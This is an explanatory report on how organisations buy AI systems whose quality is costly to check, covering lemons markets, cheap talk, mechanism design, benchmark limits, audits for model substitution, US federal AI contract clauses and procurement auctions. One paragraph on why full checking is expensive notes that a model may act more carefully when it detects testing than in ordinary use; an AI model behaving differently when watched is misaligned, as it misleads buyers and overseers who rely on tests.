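# Buying AI systems whose quality is costly to check: procurement mechanisms that draw out honest claims

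## Why can a buyer not take an AI seller's claims at face value?

Procurement is the buying of goods and services by an organisation from outside suppliers, usually under rules it sets in advance. A hospital may buy an AI system that drafts discharge letters, or a ministry may buy a general-purpose assistant for its staff. The sellers describe how accurate their systems are, how often they invent facts, and how well they resist misuse. The buyer can see the price and try a demonstration, but for most other information it must either rely on the seller or pay to find out for itself. Quality here means everything the buyer cares about in the system apart from the price, including safety.

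Sellers know more about quality than buyers do because they trained or adapted the model, ran the internal tests and saw the failures. Economists call such knowledge private information, and mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules for dealing with people who have it. Most of its results come from work on goods in general (used cars, auctioned licences, regulated monopolies), so they apply to AI only where their assumptions fit.

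### The lemons problem

Suppose that half the systems on offer are good, worth 100 to the buyer and costing 80 to supply. The other half are poor, worth 20 and costing 10. Every system is worth more than it costs, so each could be sold at a price that suits both sides. But the buyer cannot tell the two kinds apart and has to offer one price for both. A system picked at random is worth 60 on average, so the buyer will pay at most 60. Sellers of good systems have a reservation price, the lowest price they will accept, of 80, so they leave the market. The buyer realises that only poor systems remain, the price settles between 10 and 20, and two thirds of the possible gain from trade is lost because the good systems go unsold.

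*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes this problem for used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). In its model, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. At a price *p*, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell. The average quality on sale is then *p*/2, which is worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer, less than the price. This is true at every price, so no cars are sold. Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty therefore includes the honest trade it drives away, as well as what cheated buyers lose.

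Whether the market collapses depends on the share *q* of systems that are good. The average value is 20 + 80*q*, which reaches 80 when *q* is three quarters. Above that share, the buyer can afford to pay everyone 80, and the good sellers stay. But at that price they only cover their costs, while sellers of poor systems make 70 each, so a seller that could choose which kind to build would build the poor one.

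AI developers choose the quality of what they sell, whereas Akerlof took the stock of cars as given. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to offer a reliable or an unreliable model. The reliable model is slower and costs more to build and run, and only some users understand a truthful certificate of its reliability. For some values of these costs, both firms offer the unreliable model from the start, even though society would be better off if one of them offered the reliable model.

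A good seller may refuse 60 even though an extra copy of software costs almost nothing, because its reservation price also has to cover the computing power behind each query, support, adaptation to the buyer's needs, legal exposure, and any business it gives up elsewhere. Where those costs are small, the good seller may well accept 60. The harm then occurs earlier, when the seller decides how much to spend on quality.

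### When a claim costs nothing

Asking each seller which kind of system it has does not help the buyer. If the buyer believed the answer and paid 80 for a system described as good, every owner of a poor one would describe it as good and gain 70. Both kinds of seller would give the same answer, so the buyer would still face even odds of getting a good system.

A buyer can sometimes believe a claim it can't check. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, compare two versions of a hiring problem in which a firm wants to match an applicant to a demanding or an undemanding job, but only the applicant knows their own ability. In the first version, an able applicant would be bored by the undemanding job and a less able one would suffer in the demanding job. Applicants tell the truth, and the firm can believe them, because a mismatch would hurt both sides. In the second version, the demanding job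 pays more and everyone wants it, so both types claim high ability and the firm learns nothing from the claim. An AI seller facing a single yes-or-no purchase is in the same position as the applicants in the second version.

Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, found that a single advertisement can contain both credible and uninformative claims. Customers can believe that Pepto-Bismol is a stomach remedy, because its maker gains little by attracting people with athlete's foot. The claim that it is the *most soothing* remedy tells them nothing, because the maker of the least soothing one would want to say the same. "Our model translates contracts" and "our model is the safest on the market" differ in much the same way.

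A seller's claims can be vague but informative when its interests partly match the buyer's. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a sender who wants to exaggerate a little can still credibly report a range that contains the truth. The closer the two sides' interests, the narrower the ranges can be. *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes by Wolitzky (2024), shows that if the receiver has two possible actions and the sender always wants the same one, nothing the sender says can inform the receiver. But a seller with two products who doesn't care which one sells can credibly name the better one. In the notes' example, this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and the buyer gains as well. This helps the buyer compare that seller's own products, but not compare the seller with a rival.

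*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts claims that anyone can make, like those discussed so far, with verifiable claims, which a sender can withhold but cannot fake. If good sellers can prove at no cost that their systems are worth 100, they will, and the buyer can conclude that a seller who offers no proof has a poor system. Lecture notes from MIT describe this full-disclosure result and the lemons problem as rough inverses. AI sellers are somewhere in between, because they can publish real test results but choose which ones. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, point out that suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks while under-reporting safety risks and limitations. With hundreds of possible tests, a buyer can't easily conclude from one missing result that the system did badly on that test.

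### Rules that give a claim weight

A seller's claim becomes informative when the seller would lose something by making it falsely. The buyer can arrange this through the price it attaches to each claim, the chance of winning, a later penalty, or a check. *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel*, the Nobel Prize's summary of the 2007 economics award, gives an example from pollution control. A regulator must hold firms that claim high clean-up costs to a low level of activity, because otherwise every firm would claim high costs.

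An AI buyer could try the same thing with the systems above. It announces that it will definitely buy a system reported as poor, for 20, and that it will buy a system reported as good for 80, but only with probability 1/7. The owner of a poor system makes 20 − 10 = 10 by telling the truth. By lying, it makes 80 − 10 = 70 with probability 1/7, which is also 10 on average, so it gains nothing by lying.

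This small scheme is enough to illustrate the standard vocabulary.

- A **mechanism** is a set of rules, announced in advance, that turns sellers' bids or claims into a choice of seller and payments; the two-line price list is one.
- A mechanism is **incentive compatible** if no seller gains by making a false claim. The list just passes, and would fail if the chance of a sale were one in two, since a lie would then bring in 35.
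- Sellers must also be **willing to take part**: at 79 instead of 80, the good seller would stay at home.
- An **information rent** is what a seller earns above its reservation price because the buyer does not know that price, here the 10 that goes to the owner of a poor system.
- **Separating** means leading sellers of different quality to choose differently, as the list does, and **pooling** means treating them alike, as a flat offer of 60 to everyone would.
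- **Commitment** is the buyer's ability to keep to announced rules when breaking them would later pay. Once a seller has truthfully reported a good system, the buyer would like to take it for certain at 80 and keep 20. Sellers who foresee this will all report good systems.

Commitment also separates a mechanism from cheap talk. In Wolitzky's account, the receiver in cheap talk cannot commit to a response, and a receiver who can commit can bring about more outcomes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes a related problem in regulation, the ratchet effect, which arises when information is revealed gradually. A firm that reveals low costs this year may face a tougher target next year, so it has a reason to hide them now.

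The price list is a bad deal for the buyer. The buyer breaks even on poor systems and gains 20 on a good one only one time in seven, which averages about 1.4 per seller. A flat offer of 10 to every seller would bring in only poor systems but earn 5 per seller. If the buyer instead took every system reported as good at 80, it would gain 20 on each but have to pay every owner of a poor system a rent of 70 to keep that owner honest. With equal numbers of each kind, a good system is therefore worth 20 − 70 = −50 to the buyer after subtracting the rent (economists call this the virtual surplus). So a buyer who can set only prices and chances of winning does best to buy only poor systems. Penalties and checks can change this. If a false report carried an expected penalty of 70, sellers would gain nothing by lying, even with a certain sale at 80. The buyer could then take all the good systems and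 gain 20 on each.

A buyer can consider only rules under which sellers tell the truth, because any result that other rules achieve can also be achieved by truthful ones. This is the revelation principle, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences traces to Allan Gibbard's work of 1973 and, in its most general form, to Roger Myerson. Suppose each seller has found its best way to play under some set of rules. The buyer can replace those rules with a form on which each seller states its type, then make the move that a seller of that type would have made. A seller who misstates its type gets the result of a move it could have made under the original rules but preferred not to, so it gains nothing by lying.

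The principle guarantees only that truth-telling is one equilibrium, or stable way for the sellers to behave, and there may be others. The Academy gives the example of an auction in which buyers and sellers both name prices. It has infinitely many equilibria, ranging from the most efficient possible to some that benefit no one.

In this theory, an honest claim is a true claim that the seller makes out of self-interest, whatever the seller's character. The Academy writes that agents "will be truthful only if it is in their self-interest." Farrell and Rabin make the same assumption, though they note that real people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. It is a cautious assumption to design around, because rules that keep a calculating seller honest won't make a scrupulous one less honest. But incentives can only draw out what the seller knows, and an AI developer that has never seen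 its model's rarest failure can report everything it knows and still be wrong.

### Quality seen before purchase, in use, or never

Buyers depend on a seller's claims more for some qualities than for others. Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a customer can inspect before buying (the style of a dress), from experience qualities, which show only in use (the taste of a brand of tinned tuna). In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality a buyer may still doubt after the purchase. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, give the example of a car that runs again after a repair, though the owner cannot tell whether it needed a new engine or whether the garage fitted one.

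An AI system has all three. Zhang and colleagues count price, speed and interface among the things users can usually observe, and reliability among those that may stay hidden even after use, because a fluent answer can contain an invented citation and a program may fail only in unusual cases. The hospital will learn within weeks how often staff have to correct the discharge letters, but a rare and dangerous failure is harder to detect. Suppose one system fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses and another once in 10,000. In a trial of 10,000 uses, the safer system has a 90% chance of a clean record, and the more dangerous one still has a 37% chance. A clean trial is therefore weak evidence of safety, and only if somebody would have noticed a failure.

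The usual remedies also weaken as quality becomes harder to check. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licences as institutions that counter the lemons problem. A brand name works only if customers who received poor quality find out and buy less next time. For credence goods, Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that sellers will choose prices that keep them honest if a few conditions hold, among them that the buyer can verify what it received or that the seller is liable for a result that falls short. But Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, find no equilibrium free of fraud when customers cannot judge the service they need before or after buying it. How well a buyer of AI is protected therefore depends largely on whether it could prove to a court or an arbitrator that the system fell short of the claim.

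### Why full checking is expensive

A buyer could escape all of this by testing every system thoroughly before paying. Four features of AI make that costly.

First, a general-purpose model has an open range of uses and may meet requests that neither side thought of when they signed. Tests cover a narrow sample of those uses, and claims tend to go beyond what the tests support. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, examine GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions on which even experts with doctorates score only 65%. They conclude that a high score supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is much weaker evidence of ability in science in general, and on its own does little to support a claim of general graduate-level reasoning. A buyer who wants to know how well a model handles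 discharge letters has to pay for a different test.

After the sale, sellers also update the model and the software around it, and users change how they use it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so a single inspection can reassure a buyer only for a short time.

Many of the details that matter for safety are also confidential, often for good reasons, and take expertise to interpret. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An ordinary customer cannot see the model's internals or its training, so has much less information than an auditor.

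Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. If it is more careful in tests than in ordinary use, the tests will overstate how carefully it works for the buyer. Running more tests of the same kind does not help, because the errors all go in the same direction and do not average out. The buyer has to make its tests hard to distinguish from ordinary use, which requires realistic data and tasks, and these cost more.

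In the earlier example, a perfect check would let the buyer pay 80 for each good system and 10 for each poor one, raising its average earnings per system from 5 to 15. Checking every system is therefore worthwhile only if each check costs less than 10, a tenth of what a good system is worth.

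## How do AI buyers check claims today, and where does that fail?

Buyers who cannot test everything read published scores, run trials, write duties into contracts, or rely on someone else's assessment. Evidence on how well these methods work is limited. Much of it comes from experiments and simulations, and the evidence from real purchases is mostly what officials told government auditors.

### Choosing with incomplete scores

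Erlei and colleagues tested how much an accurate but incomplete score helps people choose. They recruited 330 people online to make 30 decisions each: ten on whether a picture of skin showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could answer each question alone or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems answered correctly 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents. Earlier studies suggested that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time, earning an average of 16.5 coins per decision.

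Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and a third of the poor ones. Those poor systems had learned from flawed data, so their high test scores did not carry over to real tasks. One group of 30 people, facing nine poor systems, also saw a rating of the training data and could pick out the good system with certainty.

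In the market with six poor systems, someone who picks at random earns an average of 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins, less than they would earn alone. The score rules out four of the poor systems. Four of the remaining six are good, so picking at random from those six earns an average of 19.5 coins. In the market with nine poor systems, the score still leaves three poor systems for every good one, and a random pick earns an average of only about 10 coins.

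Participants who saw accuracy scores did not use AI more often than those who saw only names, but they chose poor systems less often when they used it. Over each set of ten decisions, they earned 36 more coins when three systems were poor and 24 more when six were. With nine poor systems they earned 8 more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Participants were much worse at judging how many systems in the market were poor. They overestimated the number when poor systems were rare and underestimated it when they were common, and 30 rounds of feedback barely corrected them. Across the groups that saw only names or accuracy scores, people delegated 60% of decisions to AI when three systems were poor, and still delegated 33% when nine were, although this lost them money on average. Even people who could identify a good system with certainty used it for only 58% of decisions, which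 cost them about 147 coins out of an expected 810.

In the experiment, a check that caught only some of the poor systems could turn a bad purchase into a good one. But every score was accurate and the simulated sellers could not control what buyers saw, whereas real sellers often produce the scores themselves.

### Scores that sellers give themselves

*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) simulates a buyer that trusts such scores completely. The buyer is a router, software that sends each task to one of several AI models. A router in effect makes thousands of small purchases a day with no human looking at them.

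The simulation had ten models with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1. For seven of them, the claimed quality was almost exact. The other three claims were inflated by 0.35 to 0.45, which put them above all the others. Over 100 tasks, average quality was 0.68 with a router that chose models at random and 0.95 with one that was given their true quality. A router that chose the highest claim averaged 0.55, because it sent every task to a model with an inflated score.

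All three figures come from simulations and depend on the set-up. Prakash tested 36 combinations of the share of models with exaggerated claims, the size of the exaggeration and the number of models. Trusting the claims was worse than choosing at random in only 10 of them, mostly where at least 30% of the models had heavily exaggerated claims. When fewer claims were exaggerated, or the exaggeration was milder, trusting them could still be better than choosing at random.

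A trial with real models is consistent with this, but it is tiny. Prakash used three versions of Anthropic's Claude on ten reasoning tasks, told the weakest version to answer in one or two sentences, and gave it the highest claimed score. Choosing by claimed score scored 8.9 out of 10, against 9.3 for choosing at random. Always choosing the best model also scored 9.3, so in this trial even knowing which model was best gave no advantage over choosing at random. Claude Sonnet, the model the trial treated as best, was also the judge.

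The simulated 0.95 is also an upper limit, because Prakash gave the router the true quality without cost or error. The practical proposal is only to label each score with its origin: the seller's own claim, a record of the model's past work, a trusted third party, or an outside benchmark. The buyer could then ignore or discount scores that nobody besides the seller had checked. Prakash leaves open who the trusted third parties would be.

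### Checking which model the buyer gets

Even an accurate score doesn't help a buyer who receives a different model from the one that was scored. Many buyers use a model through an API, which lets their software send text to the model and get text back. The provider bills for a named model but could answer some requests with a cheaper one, to save money or because the named model is overloaded.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that a buyer who sees only a model's text has trouble noticing when a different version has been substituted. They trained classifiers to tell the output of four models from that of their quantised versions, which store the model's numbers less precisely so that it runs more cheaply. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than chance, although earlier researchers had reached about 98% when telling different models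 apart. Asking the models about themselves helped little. Their answers usually gave the right family and developer, but were right about size or precision less than 5% of the time. A statistical comparison of the two sets of outputs detected quantised versions of smaller models in fewer than 20% of attempts, and usually in about 5%, which is the test's false alarm rate.

Checking which model ran is easier when the provider returns the probabilities the model assigned to its words. In March 2025, 7 of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed returned at least some of these. Specialised hardware could prove which model ran, but providers would have to install it.

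*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a newer test from the company TokenRhythm Technologies that needs only the returned text. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and works out how improbable each reply is under that model. For each token (a word or part of a word), the surprise is *s* = −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to it. Let *H* and *σ*² be the mean and variance of *s* if the model itself were choosing the token. The score of a whole reply is then

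*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²).

If the advertised model wrote the reply, *z* should be close to zero. In that case *z* is approximately normal, so it would exceed 3 only about once in 740 replies. Another model will sometimes pick words that the advertised model would rarely pick, which raises *z*.

Honest providers complicate the test because they choose different temperatures (a setting for how random the model's word choices are), penalise repetition or add standing instructions, usually without telling customers. These choices shift the scores of all replies together, whereas a substitute model produces individual outliers. The auditor therefore first finds the temperature at which the batch's scores balance around zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. To set the threshold for this count, the auditor simulates honest providers under 16 to 19 legitimate settings, finds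 the count that 95% of honest audits stay within under each setting, and uses the highest.

TokenRhythm tried this on 26 connections that served either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, two openly available models. It had judged these connections honest from their documentation and a short probe. With 200 requests per audit, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on every connection. To measure detection, the company made dishonest batches in which a tenth of the replies came from another model. The test caught at least 69% of these batches in 13 of 16 settings, and the median was 99%. Two older tests, held to the same standard on false alarms, caught none in the settings where the company could compare them. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes of computing.

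So this kind of fraud can be cheap to detect, but a clean result doesn't clear a provider. In one of the 16 settings, where the substitute was an earlier release from the same family, the test caught nothing. False alarms are also a problem. A buyer that audited the provider with the 6.9% false-alarm rate every month would wrongly accuse it about once in 14 months, so a flag justifies a second audit but hardly a penalty. TokenRhythm also created the dishonest batches itself, so its results don't show how often real providers substitute models.

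The larger limitation is that the auditor needs the advertised model's weights, the numbers that define it. These are public for open models, but a buyer of a closed model does not have them and cannot run the test alone. A buyer that has confirmed which model it is getting must still find out whether that model does the job.

### What US agencies found difficult

For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases in depth and read 44 related contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. The buyers were the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from. GAO picked the cases for their variety, so they do not show how common each problem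 is across the government.

Some officials told GAO that they struggled to get technical experts, such as data scientists, to evaluate proposals, and that AI costs were hard to understand. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* cites GAO's example of Army officials who reported that some proposed licence fees for the AI in a planned combat vehicle came to about $300,000 per vehicle per year. Agencies also had trouble defining what they needed, testing systems early, and evaluating them after purchase. These problems make each other worse. An agency without experts, for example, will find it hard to write a requirement that can be tested. In some cases the agency had no requirement for AI, because the vendor had introduced the capability to it.

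Agencies also lost much of what they learned. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired a suicide-prevention system called SoKAT in January 2023, after deciding that it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify the extra cost, but officials did not document the lessons. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told a vendor about weaknesses in its model, including trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, but kept no record of that feedback either. The next agency to consider the same vendor would have had only the vendor's account to rely on. GAO recommended that all four agencies require staff to collect such lessons, and they all agreed.

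### Tests that the seller cannot see

According to Biometric Update, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), advises agencies to test proposed systems before awarding a contract and to keep monitoring them afterwards. It also advises them to use data that the vendor cannot access for independent evaluations.

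Buyers hide the test data because a seller that has the questions can train its model on them or tune the system until it passes, and the score then stops predicting how the system will handle new cases. Testing before the award also helps because the buyer can still decline to buy. Once staff depend on a system and keep their records in it, the seller knows that replacing it would be expensive.

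A hospital buying a system to draft discharge letters could hold back patient records from which its staff have already written good letters, then have each bidder's system write new ones. Doctors would mark the new letters without knowing which system wrote them. If one system makes a serious mistake in 3% of letters and another in 5%, and the mistakes are independent, the worse system would look at least as good as the better one nearly 30% of the time in a test of 100 letters each. With 500 letters each, this falls to about 6%, but the doctors would have to mark 1,000 letters for two bidders, which would take 83 hours at five minutes per letter.

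Sellers also gradually learn what is in the hidden data if the hospital tells losing bidders which letters they got wrong, or runs the same test every year. The hospital then has to pay to prepare new cases.

### The US government's AI clause

In 2026, GSA tried to include a right to test in its contracts. The background was a July 2025 order by President Trump that agencies buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (Ferraro, 2025) explains that OMB's guidance on the order required vendors to tell agencies how their models are built, trained and modified, but did not prohibit any particular model.

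In March 2026, GSA published the first draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Most of the clause concerned data, ownership and the use of American systems, but several terms dealt with quality. The draft required a contractor to hand over, on request, existing documents on its system's known biases, limitations, truthfulness concerns and performance metrics, and to make "commercial efforts" to keep the system truthful. The government could run automated tests at any time on the system as government users would see it, using its own benchmarks, which it did not have to show the contractor. The contractor had to supply the tools for these tests and report within seven days any change it identified that made the system materially less safe, accurate or truthful.

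These terms deal with two problems that ordinary buyers face. A seller can prepare for a test it has seen, and a model can change after the sale. To address the second problem, the draft also required contractors to make a reasonable effort to give agencies 30 days to test a new major version before withdrawing the old one.

If a system performed badly, the government could suspend its use until the contractor fixed the problem. A contractor that lost its contract for breaching the truthfulness and neutrality principles would have to pay the reasonable costs of removing the system.

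After strong criticism from industry, GSA asked for comments on a revised draft in June. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* lists several new protections for contractors, including an exception for trade secrets in the documents they must hand over, and written notice with a chance to fix problems before termination. The revised draft keeps the unannounced tests. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the government would have to reveal its benchmarks only if it cited biased AI as the reason for acting against a contractor. This is a sensible compromise, because secret benchmarks are harder to prepare for, but a contractor that can't see the test can't show that it was wrong.

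GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", a policy that contracting officers can apply at once while GSA prepares a formal rule. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause now applies only where a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and handles government data directly. When the clause applies, it overrides the contractor's commercial terms.

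Under the terms quoted in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and must have it acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. The government keeps the right to run automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. It can suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the problem. The seven-day notice of harmful changes remains. Contractors must also give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model, and report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning of it (Legal 500, *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause*, 2026).

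The government can also see some of what a system does in use. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that when a model retrieves documents or works through several steps, the system must provide a summary of the steps it recorded. The contractor does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* reports that GSA removed the list of neutrality principles, but contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to those principles on request.

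The accuracy term covers the contractor's effort, not the result, so a contractor is not in breach merely because its model invents a fact in 8% of its answers. The government can stop using the model if testing reveals this, but it would treat a seller that had predicted 8% the same as one that had promised 1%. Suspension therefore punishes poor quality but does little to reward honest claims over false ones. To do that, an agency would have to write the promised error rate into the order, along with the test that will measure it and what the contractor owes if the model does worse.

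The contractor may not know the true figure either. Many companies that sell AI to agencies build on another company's model. According to Legal 500, they can show due diligence on subcontractors through the subcontractors' own attestations and existing audit or certification material. A contractor can therefore repeat a model developer's unchecked claim to the government in good faith.

### What a false certification can cost

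According to Will, the final clause caps a contractor's liability for the cost of removing its system after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. The contractor would also lose the remaining business, which may matter more.

A contractor could face a much larger penalty under the False Claims Act, a US law against knowingly making false claims for government money. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*, discussing the March draft, noted that OMB had called compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment". That wording could expose a contractor to three times the government's damages, plus a penalty for every non-compliant invoice. If the government lost $400,000 by relying on a false statement, the contractor would owe $1.2 million plus the invoice penalties.

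It is unclear how much of this threat remains under the final clause. The government would have to show that the contractor knew its statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. A claim like "We made reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy" is hard to disprove, but a reported error rate that contradicts the contractor's own test records would be much easier to challenge. This gives contractors a reason to keep their claims vague and buyers a reason to insist on numbers. Whether a penalty deters false claims also depends on how likely they are to be detected.

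### Outside assessors

Few buyers could run a testing programme like the government's, and even the government cannot see how a developer trained its model. An outside assessor with access to the developer can examine things that no customer sees, and many buyers can use the same report.

A buyer first needs to know how thorough the assessment was. The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues describe would show this. They range from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous checking. Only the highest level can rule out significant deception, so an assessor can honestly issue a lowest-level certificate to a company that has hidden a serious problem. A buyer that treats all certificates alike will give such a certificate too much weight.

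In late 2026, two leading developers let outside assessors work inside their companies. On 15 October, Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI (2026) followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

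These arrangements give outsiders far better information than a buyer could get from an API, but they serve a different purpose from a purchase test. An assessor who studies a developer's safety practices may find a danger that no hospital would notice, yet learn nothing about the quality of the system's discharge letters.

The main objection to outside assessment is that developers choose their assessors and may also pay them. An assessor that depends on a developer for fees or access has a reason to avoid a harsh report, because the developer can decline to renew the arrangement. Bank examiners are a weak comparison here because they work for a public supervisor and are not chosen by the bank.

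When sellers can choose which reports to publish, a favourable report is weaker evidence of quality, even if every assessor is honest. Suppose half of all systems are good, and an assessor passes a good system 90% of the time and a poor one 20% of the time. A buyer who sees a pass can be 82% confident the system is good. If each seller instead hires three such assessors, whose errors are independent, and publishes only one favourable report, a poor system gets at least one pass 49% of the time, and a good one almost always does. The buyer's confidence after seeing a pass then falls to 67%.

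In this example, requiring sellers to disclose every assessment they commission would restore the value of the certificates, as long as buyers could tell when an assessment was missing. Assessors would still have a reason to please the developer. To remove it, someone else has to choose the assessor, which could be the buyer, a group of buyers sharing the cost, or a public body. The developer would still have to give that assessor access, and a single hospital has little power to insist on it.

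## Why can a price auction pick the worst system, and what do offers made one at a time do instead?

After a buyer has run all the tests it can afford, part of each system's quality is still hidden. Many buyers then choose a seller and a price by holding an auction in which sellers submit sealed bids and the lowest bid wins. In Kellogg Insight's *How to Award Contracts When You Are Concerned About Quality*, the economist Nicola Persico explains that some public buyers have to use these auctions for transparency. He warns that the auctions attract "fly-by-night operations" with little more than a post-office box.

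A seller that has spent little on quality can afford to bid low. Manelli and Vincent (1992), in the working-paper version of *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, concluded that when only sellers know the quality of their items, the buyer in a price auction typically gets the lowest-quality item on offer. In the published version, Manelli and Vincent (1995) worked out when an auction is the buyer's best choice and when it is better to offer sellers a take-it-or-leave-it price, one seller at a time.

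The comparison uses a second-price auction, in which the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid. The buyer also announces a reserve price, which is the most it will pay. The winner receives the reserve price if no other seller bids below it. Each seller does best to bid its reservation price, the lowest price it would accept, because its bid affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid if it wins.

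### One number for cost and quality

In Manelli and Vincent's model, one buyer wants one item and faces several sellers. Each seller has a private number *q*, which is both the quality of its item and its reservation price. Each *q* is drawn independently from the same distribution. The buyer knows this distribution but cannot see any seller's *q*, and it values an item of quality *q* at *v*(*q*). Courts cannot verify *q* either, so the contract cannot make payment depend on it.

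The model uses one number for both cost and quality, but it also works when quality varies among systems that cost the same. Zhang (2026) shows in *Optimal Procurement Design* that *q* can be the seller's cost and *v*(*q*) the average value of systems that cost that much. In *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns*, Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2022) prove that even when sellers know their cost and quality separately, the buyer loses nothing by using rules that depend on cost alone, so asking about quality as well would not help. Under these rules, the buyer treats two sellers with the same reservation price the same way even if one system is far safer, which matters most when safety has several dimensions.

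The model covers only quality that a contract cannot specify. A buyer that can measure quality and write it into the contract can hold a scoring auction instead. It announces how it will weigh price against the other terms, and the offer with the best score wins. Asker and Cantillon (2010) credit Yeon-Koo Che with showing that such an auction can be the best possible when one number can summarize what each seller privately knows about its costs. A hospital buying a system to draft discharge letters could score each system on its error rate in the hospital's own blind test. It would then face Manelli and Vincent's problem only for faults that the test misses.

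### Why a better system cannot get a better chance

The buyer would like to favour sellers with high *q*, since their systems are better, but it can't if its only tools are price and the chance of winning.

Suppose a cheap seller has a reservation price of 10 and a good seller has one of 40. The buyer's rules give a seller an 80% chance of a sale if it reports 40, but only a 30% chance if it reports 10. The extra 50 percentage points add 20 to the good seller's expected cost, so it will report truthfully only if reporting 40 raises its expected payment by at least 20. The same increase adds only 5 to the cheap seller's expected cost, so the cheap seller would gain at least 15 by reporting 40 instead of 10.

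The argument works for any two costs. Let *P*(*q*) be the chance of a sale for a seller who reports *q*, and *T*(*q*) its expected payment. Neither seller gains by imitating the other if

*T*(10) − 10*P*(10) ≥ *T*(40) − 10*P*(40), and

*T*(40) − 40*P*(40) ≥ *T*(10) − 40*P*(10).

Adding the two lines and cancelling the payments leaves 30 × [*P*(10) − *P*(40)] ≥ 0, so the good seller's chance is at most the cheap seller's.

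By the revelation principle, this limit applies to auctions, lotteries and rounds of haggling alike. A buyer cannot get round it by offering 10 first to identify the cheap sellers and then excluding everyone who accepts, because cheap sellers who expected this would refuse the 10.

So without penalties or checks, a buyer can stop favoring cheap systems by giving up some price competition, but it cannot favor good systems over cheap ones.

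### When price competition is worth keeping

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the virtual surplus, what a seller is worth to the buyer after cost and information rent:

*g*(*q*) = *v*(*q*) − *q* − *F*(*q*)/*f*(*q*).

Here *F*(*q*) is the share of sellers with a reservation price of *q* or less, and *f*(*q*) is the density of sellers at *q*, meaning how many have a reservation price very close to *q*. The ratio *F*/*f* is the rent. Suppose reservation prices are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and the buyer offers one seller 60. Raising the offer to 61 makes a sale one percentage point more likely, but the buyer also pays 1 more in the 60% of cases where the seller would have accepted 60. Each additional sale adds 0.6/0.01 = 60 in rent, so a seller with a cost of 60 in effect costs the buyer 120.

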